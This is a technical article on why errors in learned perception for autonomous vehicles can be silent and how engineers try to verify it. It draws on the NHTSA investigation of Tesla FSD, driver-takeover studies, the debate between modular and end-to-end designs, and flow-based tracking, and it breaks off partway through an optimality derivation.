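# Verifying learned perception in autonomous vehicles when its errors are silent

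## What a perception module produces and why its errors can be silent

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. The software usually has three main parts. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, planning uses that description to choose a path and a speed, and control operates the steering, brakes and motor to follow the path. In most current autonomous vehicles, the perception module consists of neural networks, which are trained on labelled examples rather than programmed with rules written by an engineer. Many of the module's mistakes produce no error message, because a wrong description of the road has the same format as a right one. These silent errors make verification difficult. Verification here means any procedure that yields evidence that a perception output or module meets a stated requirement.

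### From sensor data to an environment model

A camera records a grid of brightness and colour values many times a second. It captures fine detail such as lane paint and brake lights, but not distances, which software has to infer from size, perspective, motion or a second camera. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds has made a 60-metre round trip to a surface 30 metres away. One sweep yields a cloud of many thousands of points. Radar does much the same with radio waves. Its picture is coarse, but the change in the echo's frequency (the Doppler effect) directly shows how fast an object is approaching or receding, and fog and dust degrade radar far less than a camera image.

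From one frame of this data, the network computes a set of candidate boxes, each with a class ("car", "pedestrian"), a position, a size and a score between 0 and 1. Software discards candidates that score below a threshold and merges the remaining ones that overlap. Each resulting box is a detection, one object reported from a single frame. A tracker then matches new detections with earlier ones to build tracks. A track is a sequence of detections attributed to one object over time, with an estimated position and velocity. If the vehicle has several kinds of sensor, a fusion step combines their data, either before or after detection. Fusion only works if the software has precise figures for each sensor's position and the time of each measurement.

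The final output of perception is the environment model, which describes the vehicle's current surroundings as objects (with class, position and velocity), lanes and free space. The planner predicts where each object will be over the next few seconds, rejects candidate paths that pass too close to one, and chooses among the rest for progress and comfort. The cycle typically repeats several times a second. In this arrangement the planner has no other information about the road, so an object missing from the model plays no part in its calculation.

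### The kinds of error and what they do to the driving

Six kinds of error matter here, and they lead to quite different trouble on the road.

- A missed object (a false negative) is a real object absent from the environment model. The planner treats the space as free, and the vehicle may drive into it without braking.
- A ghost object (a false positive) is an object in the environment model that does not exist. The vehicle brakes or swerves for nothing, and the danger comes from behind. Drivers call this phantom braking. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* raises it as a possible factor in two collisions of October 2025, in each of which a Tesla had stopped on a freeway and another vehicle hit it. Nobody has established the cause, and a driver who had fallen ill or asleep would explain the stops equally well.
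- With a wrong class, the object is there under the wrong label. A cyclist labelled as a pedestrian gets a forecast at walking pace, and a concrete block labelled as a plastic bag may get no braking.
- A wrong position or speed shifts the moment at which the vehicle brakes, or puts a car from the next lane into its own.
- A swapped identity arises in the tracker, for instance when two pedestrians cross paths and each inherits the other's history. The planner then expects both to walk the wrong way. A tracker can also lose an object's history altogether, as happened in the fatal Uber crash of 2018 in Tempe, Arizona.
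- Unrecognised loss of visibility means that glare, fog, dust or dirt has removed information from the image while the module goes on reporting as if the view were clear. The vehicle keeps a speed that suits a clear road. This error tends to bring others with it, missed objects above all.

The score threshold links the first two errors. Raising the threshold removes ghost objects but also some real ones. An engineer can choose the balance but cannot eliminate both errors by adjusting the threshold alone.

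How much harm an error does depends on its size and on the speed. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives a simple stopping distance for a mobile robot, and it serves equally well for a car:

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + d_{\text{margin}}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ the delay between measurement and braking, $a$ the deceleration and $d_{\text{margin}}$ a reserve. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second, braking at 6 m/s² and a reserve of 2 metres, needs about 45 metres. If the environment model places a stationary vehicle ahead 10 metres too far away, the planner starts to brake when the modelled distance is 45 metres and the real distance is 35. The car covers 10 metres during the delay, brakes over the remaining 25, and hits the vehicle at just under 10 metres per second, or about 35 km/h. Every component worked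 as designed, and the only fault was the modelled distance, which was well within its plausible range.

### Faults that announce themselves, and failures that do not

Vehicle engineers have long experience with hardware and communication faults, most of which the receiving program can detect without any information about the road. It only has to check that data arrives on time and in the agreed form. A dead sensor stops sending data. A corrupted message fails its checksum, a number that the sender computes from the content and the receiver recomputes to compare. A program that hangs misses its deadline, which the receiver detects with a timer. Once a fault is detected, the vehicle can slow down, switch to a backup or hand over to a person.

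A silent failure is a wrong output delivered in valid form, with no error signal and often with high confidence. It passes checks on the message's timing, checksum and range of values. For example, an empty list of pedestrians is valid even when the module has missed someone, and on most roads it is correct most of the time.

Or, who heads a company called STATE16 and reviews work on robots and vehicles that learned models control, puts the idea into a formula at the level of actions. In slightly simplified notation, a silent failure occurs when

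$$\text{the system authorises the action, and } (M = 0 \text{ or } V = 0).$$

$M$ is 1 if the action is acceptable given the true physical state, and $V$ is 1 if the evidence available at that moment is enough to justify it. This definition is wider than the one above because an action that turned out harmless still counts as a silent failure if the evidence did not justify it. The extra condition is useful in practice because $V$ depends only on data the vehicle has, while $M$ depends on the true state of the world, which is not available to the vehicle.

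The central difficulty is that a vehicle on the road has no access to ground truth, the actual state of the scene. In a labelled dataset people have drawn the correct boxes by hand, and in a simulator the program placed every object, so an engineer can compare the output with the truth and count the errors. If some component of the vehicle could provide the truth while driving, the vehicle would use that component for perception. Every check while driving is therefore indirect. It compares the output with something that should agree with it: a rule about what is physically possible, the output from a moment earlier, another sensor, or signals inside the network.

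An indirect check can go wrong in two ways. If the two sources being compared disagree, the check doesn't show which is wrong, so it may flag a correct output. Even if they agree, the same cause may have produced errors in both. For example, low sun can blind two cameras at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which one condition defeats several supposedly independent channels.

### Why a high confidence score is not evidence of correctness

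The score attached to each detection looks like the obvious way out, since the vehicle could simply distrust anything with a low score. It helps to look at where the number comes from. In many classifiers the network computes one raw value $z_k$ for each class $k$ and converts the values into scores with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Raw values of 6, 1 and 0 for "car", "pedestrian" and "cyclist" give "car" a score of 0.99. Raw values of −4, −9 and −10 give the same score, because only the differences between them matter. The scores must add up to one, so a patch that resembles none of the three classes can still get 0.99 for the closest one. Many detectors add a "background" class or score each class separately, which removes this problem. But the score is still calculated only from the image and from weights fitted to past images, so a life-sized photograph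 of a car on the back of a lorry may produce nearly the same raw values as a car.

Scores are useful if they are calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. An engineer can measure calibration on labelled data, but the result is an average over that kind of data. It guarantees nothing about detections in fog if the labelled data contained little fog, or about any single detection. Similarly, Or writes that model likelihood "is not a safety certificate".

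The most dangerous error is a missed object, which has no box and therefore no confidence score. The detector may have produced a weak candidate, but the software discards any candidate below the threshold before the planner runs. Giving less weight to low-scoring detections therefore doesn't help the planner when the detector misses a pedestrian.

### The US investigation of Tesla's FSD in reduced visibility

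Since 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been examining a possible silent failure of this sort in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), now sold as FSD (Supervised). FSD relies on cameras alone and, despite its name, is a driver-assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and intervene when necessary.

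NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on October 17, 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) lists four crashes with FSD engaged, in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them the Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. The agency first described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had narrowed this to a failure to detect the degraded state and to warn the driver, which is more relevant to silent errors.

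The part of FSD under suspicion is what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system. Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with radar. In mid-2021 the company began to move to cameras only, and it developed this system and released it as a software update. The system is meant to detect when something has impaired the cameras' view and alert the driver early enough to respond. That makes it a runtime monitor, a program that assesses perception while the vehicle drives and can raise an alarm. Like every other check on the road, it has to work without ground truth, so it can fail silently too. If it misses glare, the driver gets no alert, just as on a clear day.

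On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. A Reuters report in Malay Mail applied this finding about lost or undetected vehicles to "many of the crashes reviewed". NHTSA's closing summary of the preliminary evaluation does not make clear whether it also applies to the original nine. Where it does apply, the crash combined two of the errors listed above, a missed object and a loss of visibility that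 nothing on board reported in time.

Tesla started work on an update to the degradation detection system on June 28, 2024, the day after it submitted its report on a fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's own analysis was that the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. That effect could have been an earlier alert rather than an avoided collision, and NHTSA mentions no expected benefit for the other six crashes. In March 2026 the agency did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

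The nine crashes are also little evidence of how often the system fails. NHTSA learned of them because they were crashes, and nobody has published how often the system met glare or fog and gave a proper warning. NHTSA also believes that crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla told it that limits in the company's data and labelling had prevented uniform identification of the relevant crashes.

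On July 2, 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for some of the missing information. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, and for the true alarms, false alarms and misses of two versions of the detection software. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, how long recognition takes once an obscurant comes into view, and what confidence value triggers an alert. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and the agency wants the reasons and any tests of whether drivers still notice the alert. It has also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

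One of NHTSA's questions to Tesla concerns the trade-off between ghost objects and missed ones. NHTSA asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected the rate of missed objects. Most answers were due on August 12, 2026, but a memo from NHTSA (2026) records an extension to September 23 for this one.

Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published in October, describes the engineering analysis as still under way. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and six more incidents that may be related, and NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall. The findings above come from an investigation and are not a ruling. NHTSA writes of an "alleged defect" and of data that "raise concerns". The case has not led to a recall, although some robotaxi software has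 been recalled.

### Drivers who get no warning

Tesla's system, like every driver-assistance system, relies on the human driver as the last check. In its July letter, NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that it was up to them to intervene. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers in a moving-base simulator to test how well people perform in that role.

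Each participant went through six events in which the automation failed to respond to a hazard and issued no takeover request. In three events the hazard was in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three it was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. Drivers did not intervene in about 15 percent of the analysed events. The average lead time, the margin left when a driver took over, was 1.1 seconds. At 50 km/h a car covers about 15 metres in that time, but it needs about 16 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s². Lead time was roughly a second shorter for hidden hazards than for visible ones, and more than half a second shorter at night than during the day.

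These figures probably overstate how well a human supervisor responds to silent failures. The participants had practised one silent failure beforehand and then met six in a single drive, whereas a car owner may go months without one. A takeover also counted as a success as soon as the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake past a tenth of its travel. The simulator then paused, so nobody measured whether the manoeuvre would have avoided the collision.

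The study also tested whether a display could help. Three of the four groups had an augmented-reality overlay on the windscreen showing the objects the system had detected, the path it planned, or both. During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing or the planned path ran straight through it, so an attentive driver could spot the mistake. Wang and colleagues found no significant direct effect of any display on whether drivers took over. They did find an indirect effect, in that the displays raised drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness, and drivers with higher ratings took over more often. The boxes raised awareness ratings the most. The overlays with the planned path instead raised trust in the system, by 16 to 21 points on a scale from 0 to 91, even though the system failed six times during the drive.

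## How learned perception differs from a hand-built pipeline

A car travelling at 20 metres per second approaches a delivery van parked at the kerb. As in the earlier example, the car needs about 45 metres to stop. A pedestrian steps out from behind the van, and the car does not brake. The design of the perception software largely determines how far an engineer can trace that failure and whether anyone could have ruled it out beforehand.

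### Five steps written by hand

Before they adopted neural networks, engineers usually wrote lidar perception as a chain of small geometric programs. The example below uses illustrative thresholds and assumes ten lidar scans a second.

| Step | What the program does | A requirement for it | A silent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground removal | Fits a plane to the road and deletes points less than 20 cm above it | Keep some points of any object over 30 cm tall, up to a stated gradient | A person lying in the road disappears with the road surface |
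| Clustering | Groups points less than 50 cm apart, deletes groups of fewer than 20 | Form a separate group for any object at least 50 cm from its neighbours | A pedestrian 30 cm from the van becomes part of the van |
| Classification | Labels each group by its height and width | Label as "pedestrian" anything 1 to 2.1 m tall and 0.3 to 1 m wide | Someone pushing a bicycle fits no class on the list |
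| Matching | Assigns each group to the nearest track within 1 m | Never link positions more than 1 m apart in successive scans | The pedestrian inherits the track of someone who has just walked behind the van |
| Filtering | Estimates velocity, assuming that it hardly changes, and reports a track after three scans | Bring the velocity error below 0.5 m/s within five scans of a steady walk | A child stops, then runs, and the estimate lags behind |

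An engineer can save and inspect the output of every step. Suppose the pedestrian stepped out 30 centimetres from the van's bodywork and the environment model contained only the van. The recording shows that her points survived ground removal, but the clustering program then grouped them with the van's because its distance limit is 50 centimetres. The engineer can lower the limit to 25 centimetres and work out what else that will change. If the lidar's rows are 0.4 degrees apart, neighbouring rows land more than 25 centimetres apart on any surface beyond about 36 metres. The program would then split a distant pedestrian into horizontal slices, each too small to keep.

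The 20-point minimum allows similar arithmetic. A lidar with angular spacings $\Delta\theta$ and $\Delta\varphi$, in radians, puts roughly

$$n \approx \frac{w\,h}{d^2\,\Delta\theta\,\Delta\varphi}$$

points on an upright object of width $w$ and height $h$ at distance $d$. With spacings of 0.2 and 0.4 degrees, an adult half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall returns about 39 points at 30 metres, but fewer than 20 beyond 42 metres. A child 1.1 metres tall and 35 centimetres wide drops out beyond 28 metres. The car needs 45 metres to stop, so this pipeline reports both of them too late even on an empty road in clear weather. It loses another 4 metres while the filter waits for the third scan.

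A hand-built pipeline, like a network, can fail without raising an error, and its programmers also have to think of every kind of object and movement in advance. Its advantage is that a wrong assumption is written in the code as a number or a rule, where a reviewer can find it with simple calculations before the car drives.

### A learned detector in the chain

Most perception software is still modular, but a network now replaces the ground removal, clustering and classification steps, and separate programs match and filter its detections. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a survey of perception designs, gives the open-source platforms Autoware and Apollo as examples.

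A lidar detector of this kind typically sorts the points into a grid seen from above and computes a list of numbers for each cell. These bird's-eye-view (BEV) features are a latent representation, meaning values a network computes between its input and its output. The last layers turn them into boxes and scores. No programmer set a minimum of 20 points, so if the training data contained enough people half hidden behind vehicles, the network may well report the pedestrian from a dozen.

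If the learned detector misses a pedestrian, the engineer can still inspect the input, the list of boxes and everything after it. If the list has no box for her, the matching and filtering programs that run later didn't cause the miss. But the detector itself contains millions of numbers to which nobody assigned a meaning, so the engineer has to guess at a cause, such as too few training examples of people beside vans. The engineer then adds examples, retrains the detector and checks whether it still misses her. If it now detects her, the new data fixed the problem, but the original cause is still a guess.

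The requirement also changes from a rule about gaps and heights to a rate, such as "on the test set, report at least 99 percent of pedestrians within 45 metres who are at least half visible". This is useful, but it covers only the people in the test set and doesn't specify which 1 percent of them the detector may miss.

### Why "detect every pedestrian" is not a specification over pixels

Let $w$ be the state of the world, $s(w)$ the sensor data it produces and $f$ the network. The obvious requirement is that for every $w$ in the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather and speeds in which the system is meant to drive,

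$$\text{pedestrian at } q \text{ in } w \iff \text{pedestrian box at } q \text{ in } f(s(w)).$$

The left side of the requirement describes the world, but the network receives only $s(w)$. To restate the requirement in terms of pixels, someone would have to define the set of all images that show a pedestrian at a given place. Nobody has such a definition, and anyone who did could run it as a program instead of using the network. Training instead fits a function to labelled images, which are examples from that set.

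Even a perfect definition of that sort would not be enough. In *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2022) call perception "anti-causal" because the world causes the sensor data and the software must infer the world from that data. Different worlds can produce the same data. If a camera frame of a life-sized photograph of a pedestrian on the van's rear door is identical to a frame of a real pedestrian, $f$ returns the same boxes for both, so it either misses the real pedestrian or reports one who isn't there. Training cannot remove this ambiguity, but a second sensor or a few more frames may.

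Someone also has to decide how much of a pedestrian must be visible before a miss counts as a fault. A pedestrian completely hidden behind a van appears in no pixels, but a moment later the camera may catch one shoe under the bumper.

Engineers can write partial specifications. One common kind requires that the boxes for a particular image stay the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Formal verification can prove this for some networks, but the proof doesn't show that the original boxes were right. Other specifications apply only to the output, such as a requirement that two solid objects never occupy the same space. Jha and colleagues propose that the environment model as a whole should be "safely approximate", meaning that any behaviour that looks safe in the model must be safe in the real world, though safe behaviour may look unsafe in the model. Under this rule, the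 model may place the pedestrian half a metre closer to the car's path than she is, but may not leave her out.

### Code review, coverage and retraining

A reviewer reading the hand-built clustering program can see that it deletes groups of fewer than 20 points and object to that rule. A neural network's code consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and it is the same whether the weights are good, bad or random. Reviewers still catch mistakes in the code around the network, such as a wrong coordinate transform, but they learn almost nothing about which pedestrians the network will miss.

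Test coverage has a similar problem. It measures the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have run. In the hand-built pipeline, a branch that no test has reached might be the rule for wheelchairs, so testers can see what they have missed. In a network, a single image runs nearly every statement. Most of the branching is in simple functions such as the ReLU, which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. A million of these allow up to $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ on-off patterns, and no test set reaches more than a tiny fraction of them. Testers can count how many units a test set switches on, but no unit has a written purpose, so a high count doesn't establish that the tests included half-hidden pedestrians.

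Retraining causes trouble of its own. When an engineer lowers the minimum from 20 points to 10, the clustering program treats only groups of 10 to 19 points differently. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ instead changes the weights $\theta$ by $-\eta\nabla_\theta L$, where $L$ is the error on the new examples. To a first approximation, the output for any other image $x$ then changes by

$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta\,\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta L.$$

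Training a network on one image also changes its output for another unless the two gradients are orthogonal, which is rarely exactly true when the same weights process both images. Each change is tiny, but over thousands of steps, new pictures of people beside vans can lower the score of a cyclist at night from just above the detection threshold to just below it. Engineers should repeat the old tests after every retraining, but they cannot list in advance the inputs for which the behaviour will change.

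### Detection, tracking and prediction in one network

A modular pipeline passes little from one stage to the next. A tracker receives a box, a class and a score, and cannot go back to the points to check a doubtful detection. Stratil and colleagues use the term "unified perception" for designs that join the stages and train them together while still producing tracks, predicted paths or maps of occupied space. They distinguish three types:

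- Early unified perception joins detection and tracking and leaves prediction to a separate program.
- Late unified perception receives detections and joins tracking with prediction.
- Full unified perception performs all three tasks from raw sensor data.

End-to-end driving lies outside this classification because it includes planning.

The survey also distinguishes explicit from implicit tracking, which bears more directly on verification. Explicit tracking gives each object an identity that persists from frame to frame, while implicit tracking carries information forward in the latent representation without assigning identities. If an engineer suspects that the system gave the pedestrian someone else's history behind the van, they can look up the track number only if tracking is explicit. All the early unified designs in the survey track explicitly, while most of the full ones track implicitly.

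What a joint design can do for a hidden pedestrian is clearest in an example from 2020 by Liang, Yang and colleagues, in *PnPNet*. Their software keeps a memory of BEV features and another of past trajectories. At each time step it scores every pairing of a detection with a track and picks the best overall assignment. If a track finds no partner, perhaps because a van is in the way, the software searches the features around the object's last position and continues the track at the best-scoring place. It then re-estimates the confidence and recent positions of each track, which can remove a ghost object that the detector had let through. Training minimises the sum

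$$L = L_{\text{detect}} + L_{\text{track}} + L_{\text{predict}},$$

so a badly predicted path can alter the features that the detector uses. Liang and colleagues report better recovery of hidden objects and more accurate predictions than earlier methods on two driving datasets. The memory helps only if the pedestrian was visible before she went behind the van. And although Liang and colleagues describe the whole model as trainable end to end, Stratil and colleagues point out that the paper does not address how the training signal gets through the matching step.

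Whether joint training improves perception in general is much less clear. A survey by Stratil and colleagues collected published tracking scores for early unified designs on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The scores use AMOTA, which combines misses, ghosts and swapped identities, and higher is better. The best lidar design scores 0.710 and the best camera-only design 0.554, but this gap probably comes more from the sensor than from the degree of integration. The camera-only designs that score highest carry each object forward as a latent "query", but the designs also differ in detectors and training. In DeTra, a full unified design, blocking the training signal between some stages unexpectedly improved the results, which is evidence against the view that more joint training is always better. The survey concludes that a systematic comparison of modular, unified and end-to-end perception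 is still missing. Outsiders would struggle to make one because about 74 percent of the full unified designs have no public code.

### Planning directly from sensor data

An end-to-end driving network turns sensor data into a path or steering commands, and need not output any detected objects along the way. It can learn from recordings of driving, without people having to draw boxes around objects. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) traces the idea to ALVINN, a 1989 system that steered along roads using a network with a single hidden layer of 29 units.

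In the scene with the van, an engineer can inspect the images and the planned path. If the car drives on, the path doesn't show why. The network may have missed the pedestrian, predicted that she would stop, or learned from drivers who brake late. "Missed object" has no direct meaning for a system without an object list, although engineers can train a small probe to look for pedestrians in the latent representation. Requirements have to concern behaviour, for instance that the car keeps at least a metre from every pedestrian. Engineers can check this in a simulator, where the pedestrians' positions are known.

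Some recent networks also produce a written explanation. NVIDIA's Alpamayo takes in the car's recent motion and images from several cameras, and first generates a short text that links a driving decision to its causes. A second network, the action expert, then refines random noise into acceleration and curvature values, which give the path (*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, 2026). *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) adds reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to make the text consistent with the driving.

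This is a real improvement for the engineer with the van, since a text that mentions no pedestrian is a clue. But the text is weak evidence that the network perceived the scene correctly. The action expert uses the first network's internal values for the images as well as for the text, so the path can depend on things the text leaves out. The text and the path can also agree when both are wrong. If the network has missed the pedestrian, "the lane is clear, keep speed" agrees with a path that runs into her.

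### The dispute over explicit outputs

Jha and colleagues argue for explicit intermediate outputs because people define safety in terms of pedestrians, distances and lanes. A program that checks safety therefore needs an environment model in those terms and can't rely on the latent variables of a learned classifier.

The Uber crash in Tempe shows why intermediate labels are useful in practice. Jha and colleagues, following the US accident investigators, list the labels that the software gave to the victim, who was crossing the road with a bicycle. The software labeled her "vehicle" from radar data 5.6 seconds before impact and "other" from lidar data at 5.2 seconds. The label returned to "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds, alternated between the two from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds, and then went from "bicycle" to "unknown" and back to "bicycle". The software had detected her for more than five seconds without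 arriving at a usable model. Investigators could reconstruct this because there was a label for every moment. A network that outputs only a path would have given them no labels to examine.

The opposing argument is that a bounding box leaves out too much about a person, such as that she is looking at her phone or already has one foot off the kerb. Liang and colleagues object that such a narrow interface prevents later stages from correcting earlier mistakes. Stratil and colleagues add that some steps in producing boxes, such as picking the single best match, block the training signal, so the detector can't learn from the planner's errors.

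A network can output boxes and also pass latent features to the planner, but the boxes then no longer limit what the planner can use. The planner may brake for a pedestrian who has no box, or drive towards one who has. The vehicle may therefore not act on the boxes that an engineer has verified. Explicit outputs fully support verification only if the planner relies on them alone, or if a separate check uses them to veto its plans. Of these two options, only the first discards the information in the latent features.

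### What developers say they build

Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers, is committed to the end-to-end approach. An undated slide deck contrasts conventional "AV1.0" with Wayve's "AV2.0", an end-to-end system that works without high-definition maps. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, also describes FSD as an end-to-end network, according to *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a page about his June keynote. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes him as saying that Tesla's earlier modular approach was "so much easier to debug", but that writing human values into code proved very difficult. According to Teslarati, Tesla has since built tools to make the network interpretable, including one that reconstructs the scene in 3D.

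Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to many carmakers, keeps sensing, planning and acting separate. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes a system in which each of these components has its own model or models. In its slides for investors, the company defends this design by arguing that built-in abstractions add statistical bias, because they can't express everything in the scene, but reduce variance, the tendency to fit the training data too closely and fail on new cases. GM's *Compound AI* claims that the whole industry is converging on end-to-end learning with some structure put back for inspection and validation.

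NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software runs a safety-certified perception and planning stack alongside an end-to-end stack with Alpamayo. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* likewise describes pairing Alpamayo with "independent safety checks". Running two stacks could expose a silent failure, since one might detect a pedestrian that the other missed. In these two descriptions, NVIDIA does not explain how the vehicle chooses when the stacks disagree.

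Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which an encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths. The components exchange latent features and are trained together. The model also outputs explicit objects and road elements, which Waymo uses to validate the result while driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) favours fewer, larger models over many specialised modules but rejects a pure end-to-end design as a black box. "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate," Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

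Waymo's answer to that risk is a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Waymo calls this layer independent, but it is also AI-based, and according to the 2025 post, the main model produces signals for the validation. If the encoder misses the pedestrian behind the van and the layer relies on the objects the encoder detects, a path that would hit her passes the check. Waymo doesn't explain in either post how the layer would detect an object the encoder missed, or say how often the layer blocks a path.

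## Structured prediction: outputs that must satisfy stated constraints

The onboard layer that Waymo describes applies rules to a path the model has already planned. Rules can also apply one step earlier, to the environment model. A detector that compares each score with a threshold decides on every box and label separately, so it can report that a traffic light is both red and green. Structured prediction means choosing many linked outputs jointly, subject to constraints an engineer has written down.

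Suppose the network gives each possible output $i$ a score $\theta_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the software accepts that output and 0 if it doesn't. Thresholding at zero accepts every output with a positive score. Structured prediction picks the combination with the highest total from a feasible set $\mathcal{F}$, which contains only the combinations that satisfy the constraints:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y\in\mathcal{F}} \sum_i \theta_i\, y_i$$

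If "red" scores +2 and "green" scores +1, thresholding accepts both. If $\mathcal{F}$ excludes that pair, the possible totals are 2 for red alone, 1 for green alone and 0 for neither, so the software reports red. Without constraints, thresholding and maximizing the total would agree, since every positive score raises the total.

An engineer can write these constraints down exactly and a short program can check them because, unlike "detect every pedestrian", they concern only the output, but the scores remain as hard to verify as before.

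### Tracking as a flow problem

Tracking suits this approach because the decision to keep a detection depends on the frames before and after it. Frossard and Urtasun (2018), in *End-to-end Learning of Multi-sensor 3D Tracking by Detection*, use four kinds of yes-or-no variable:

- $y^{\text{det}}_j$ is 1 if the software keeps detection $j$ as real.
- $y^{\text{link}}_{j,k}$ is 1 if detections $j$ and $k$, from successive frames, belong to the same object.
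- $y^{\text{new}}_j$ is 1 if a track starts at detection $j$.
- $y^{\text{end}}_j$ is 1 if a track ends there.

Every detection has to satisfy

$$y^{\text{new}}_j + \sum_{i} y^{\text{link}}_{i,j} \;=\; y^{\text{det}}_j \;=\; y^{\text{end}}_j + \sum_{k} y^{\text{link}}_{j,k},$$

where $i$ runs over the previous frame and $k$ over the next. Links in plus start equals detection, and detection equals links out plus end. A track therefore behaves like one unit of water that enters the network at its start, passes through its detections and leaves at its end. Two tracks can't share a detection, a track can't split in two, and no link can lead to a detection that the software has discarded.

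The scores then determine which tracks to keep. Suppose starting and ending a track each have a penalty of 0.8, and each link has a reward of 0.1. The table gives the totals for a few short tracks.

| What the detector reports | Calculation | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sighting at +1 | 1 − 1.6 | −0.6 | Deleted |
| Two successive sightings at +1 | 2 + 0.1 − 1.6 | +0.5 | Kept |
| Two successive sightings at +0.5 | 1 + 0.1 − 1.6 | −0.5 | Deleted |
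| Three successive sightings at +0.5 | 1.5 + 0.2 − 1.6 | +0.1 | Kept |
| Two sightings at +1 with an empty frame between them | 2 − 3.2 | −1.2 | Both deleted |

Engineers like this method because it removes ghost objects, such as the reflection in the first row, which produces a box in a single frame and is deleted even though its score is positive. But the solver applies the same arithmetic to a pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a van. It deletes her first sighting, and at ten frames a second a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 2 metres before the second. If she is half hidden and scores only +0.5, the solver needs a third sighting to keep the track, and by then the car has covered 4 metres.

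The last row shows a worse error. The detector found her in two of the three frames, with a good score each time, but the output contains no one. Links connect only successive frames, so each sighting becomes a separate track, with start and end penalties that outweigh its score. Thresholding would have reported her in both frames. The constraint caused this failure, which is silent because the output is valid and the solver finished normally.

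An engineer can reduce the effect by removing the penalty for ending a track in the newest frame, because the data has ended there but the track hasn't. A lone new detection of a real object then totals +0.2 and is kept, but so is a new false detection. The engineer can also allow links across a gap. The software could also pass deleted detections with positive scores to the planner as unconfirmed objects, so that the car at least slows down. The effect also depends on how many frames the solver considers together.

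### Whole-number answers and how to check them

With a few hundred variables, no computer can try every combination of zeros and ones, and integer programming in general is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance. The usual workaround is to let each variable take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program that standard software solves quickly. The solution may then contain fractions, such as 0.5 for a variable that marks whether a pedestrian is present.

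With the flow equations, the solution can't be fractional, provided that the solver returns a corner of the feasible region. If this linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner. The equations can be written as $Ay=0$, with two rows per detection. Each link appears in exactly two rows, with +1 where it enters a detection and −1 where it leaves another. Each detection variable also appears once with +1 and once with −1, while each start or end appears only once. A matrix with this pattern is totally unimodular, meaning that every square submatrix has determinant −1, 0 or 1. By Cramer's rule, each coordinate of a corner is a ratio of determinants whose denominator is 1 or −1, so it is a whole number.

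Extra constraints can make the linear program's best solution fractional. Suppose three candidate boxes all overlap one another, each is worth 1, and no two overlapping boxes may both be kept. The linear program's best solution keeps half of each box, for a total of 1.5, while the best whole-number solution keeps one box, for a total of 1. The software can detect the fractions and switch to a slower integer solver.

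Once the solver has produced an answer, a separate program can check it without running the network. To check feasibility, it adds up both sides of the flow equations for every detection. Optimality takes one more step. Choose any number $\lambda$ for each equation. Because $Ay=0$, subtracting $A^{\top}\lambda$ from the scores leaves every feasible total unchanged, so

$$\theta^{\top}y=(\theta-A^{\top}\lambda)^{\top}y\;\le\;\sum_i \max\!\big(0,\ \theta_i-(A^{\top}\lambda)_i\big).$$

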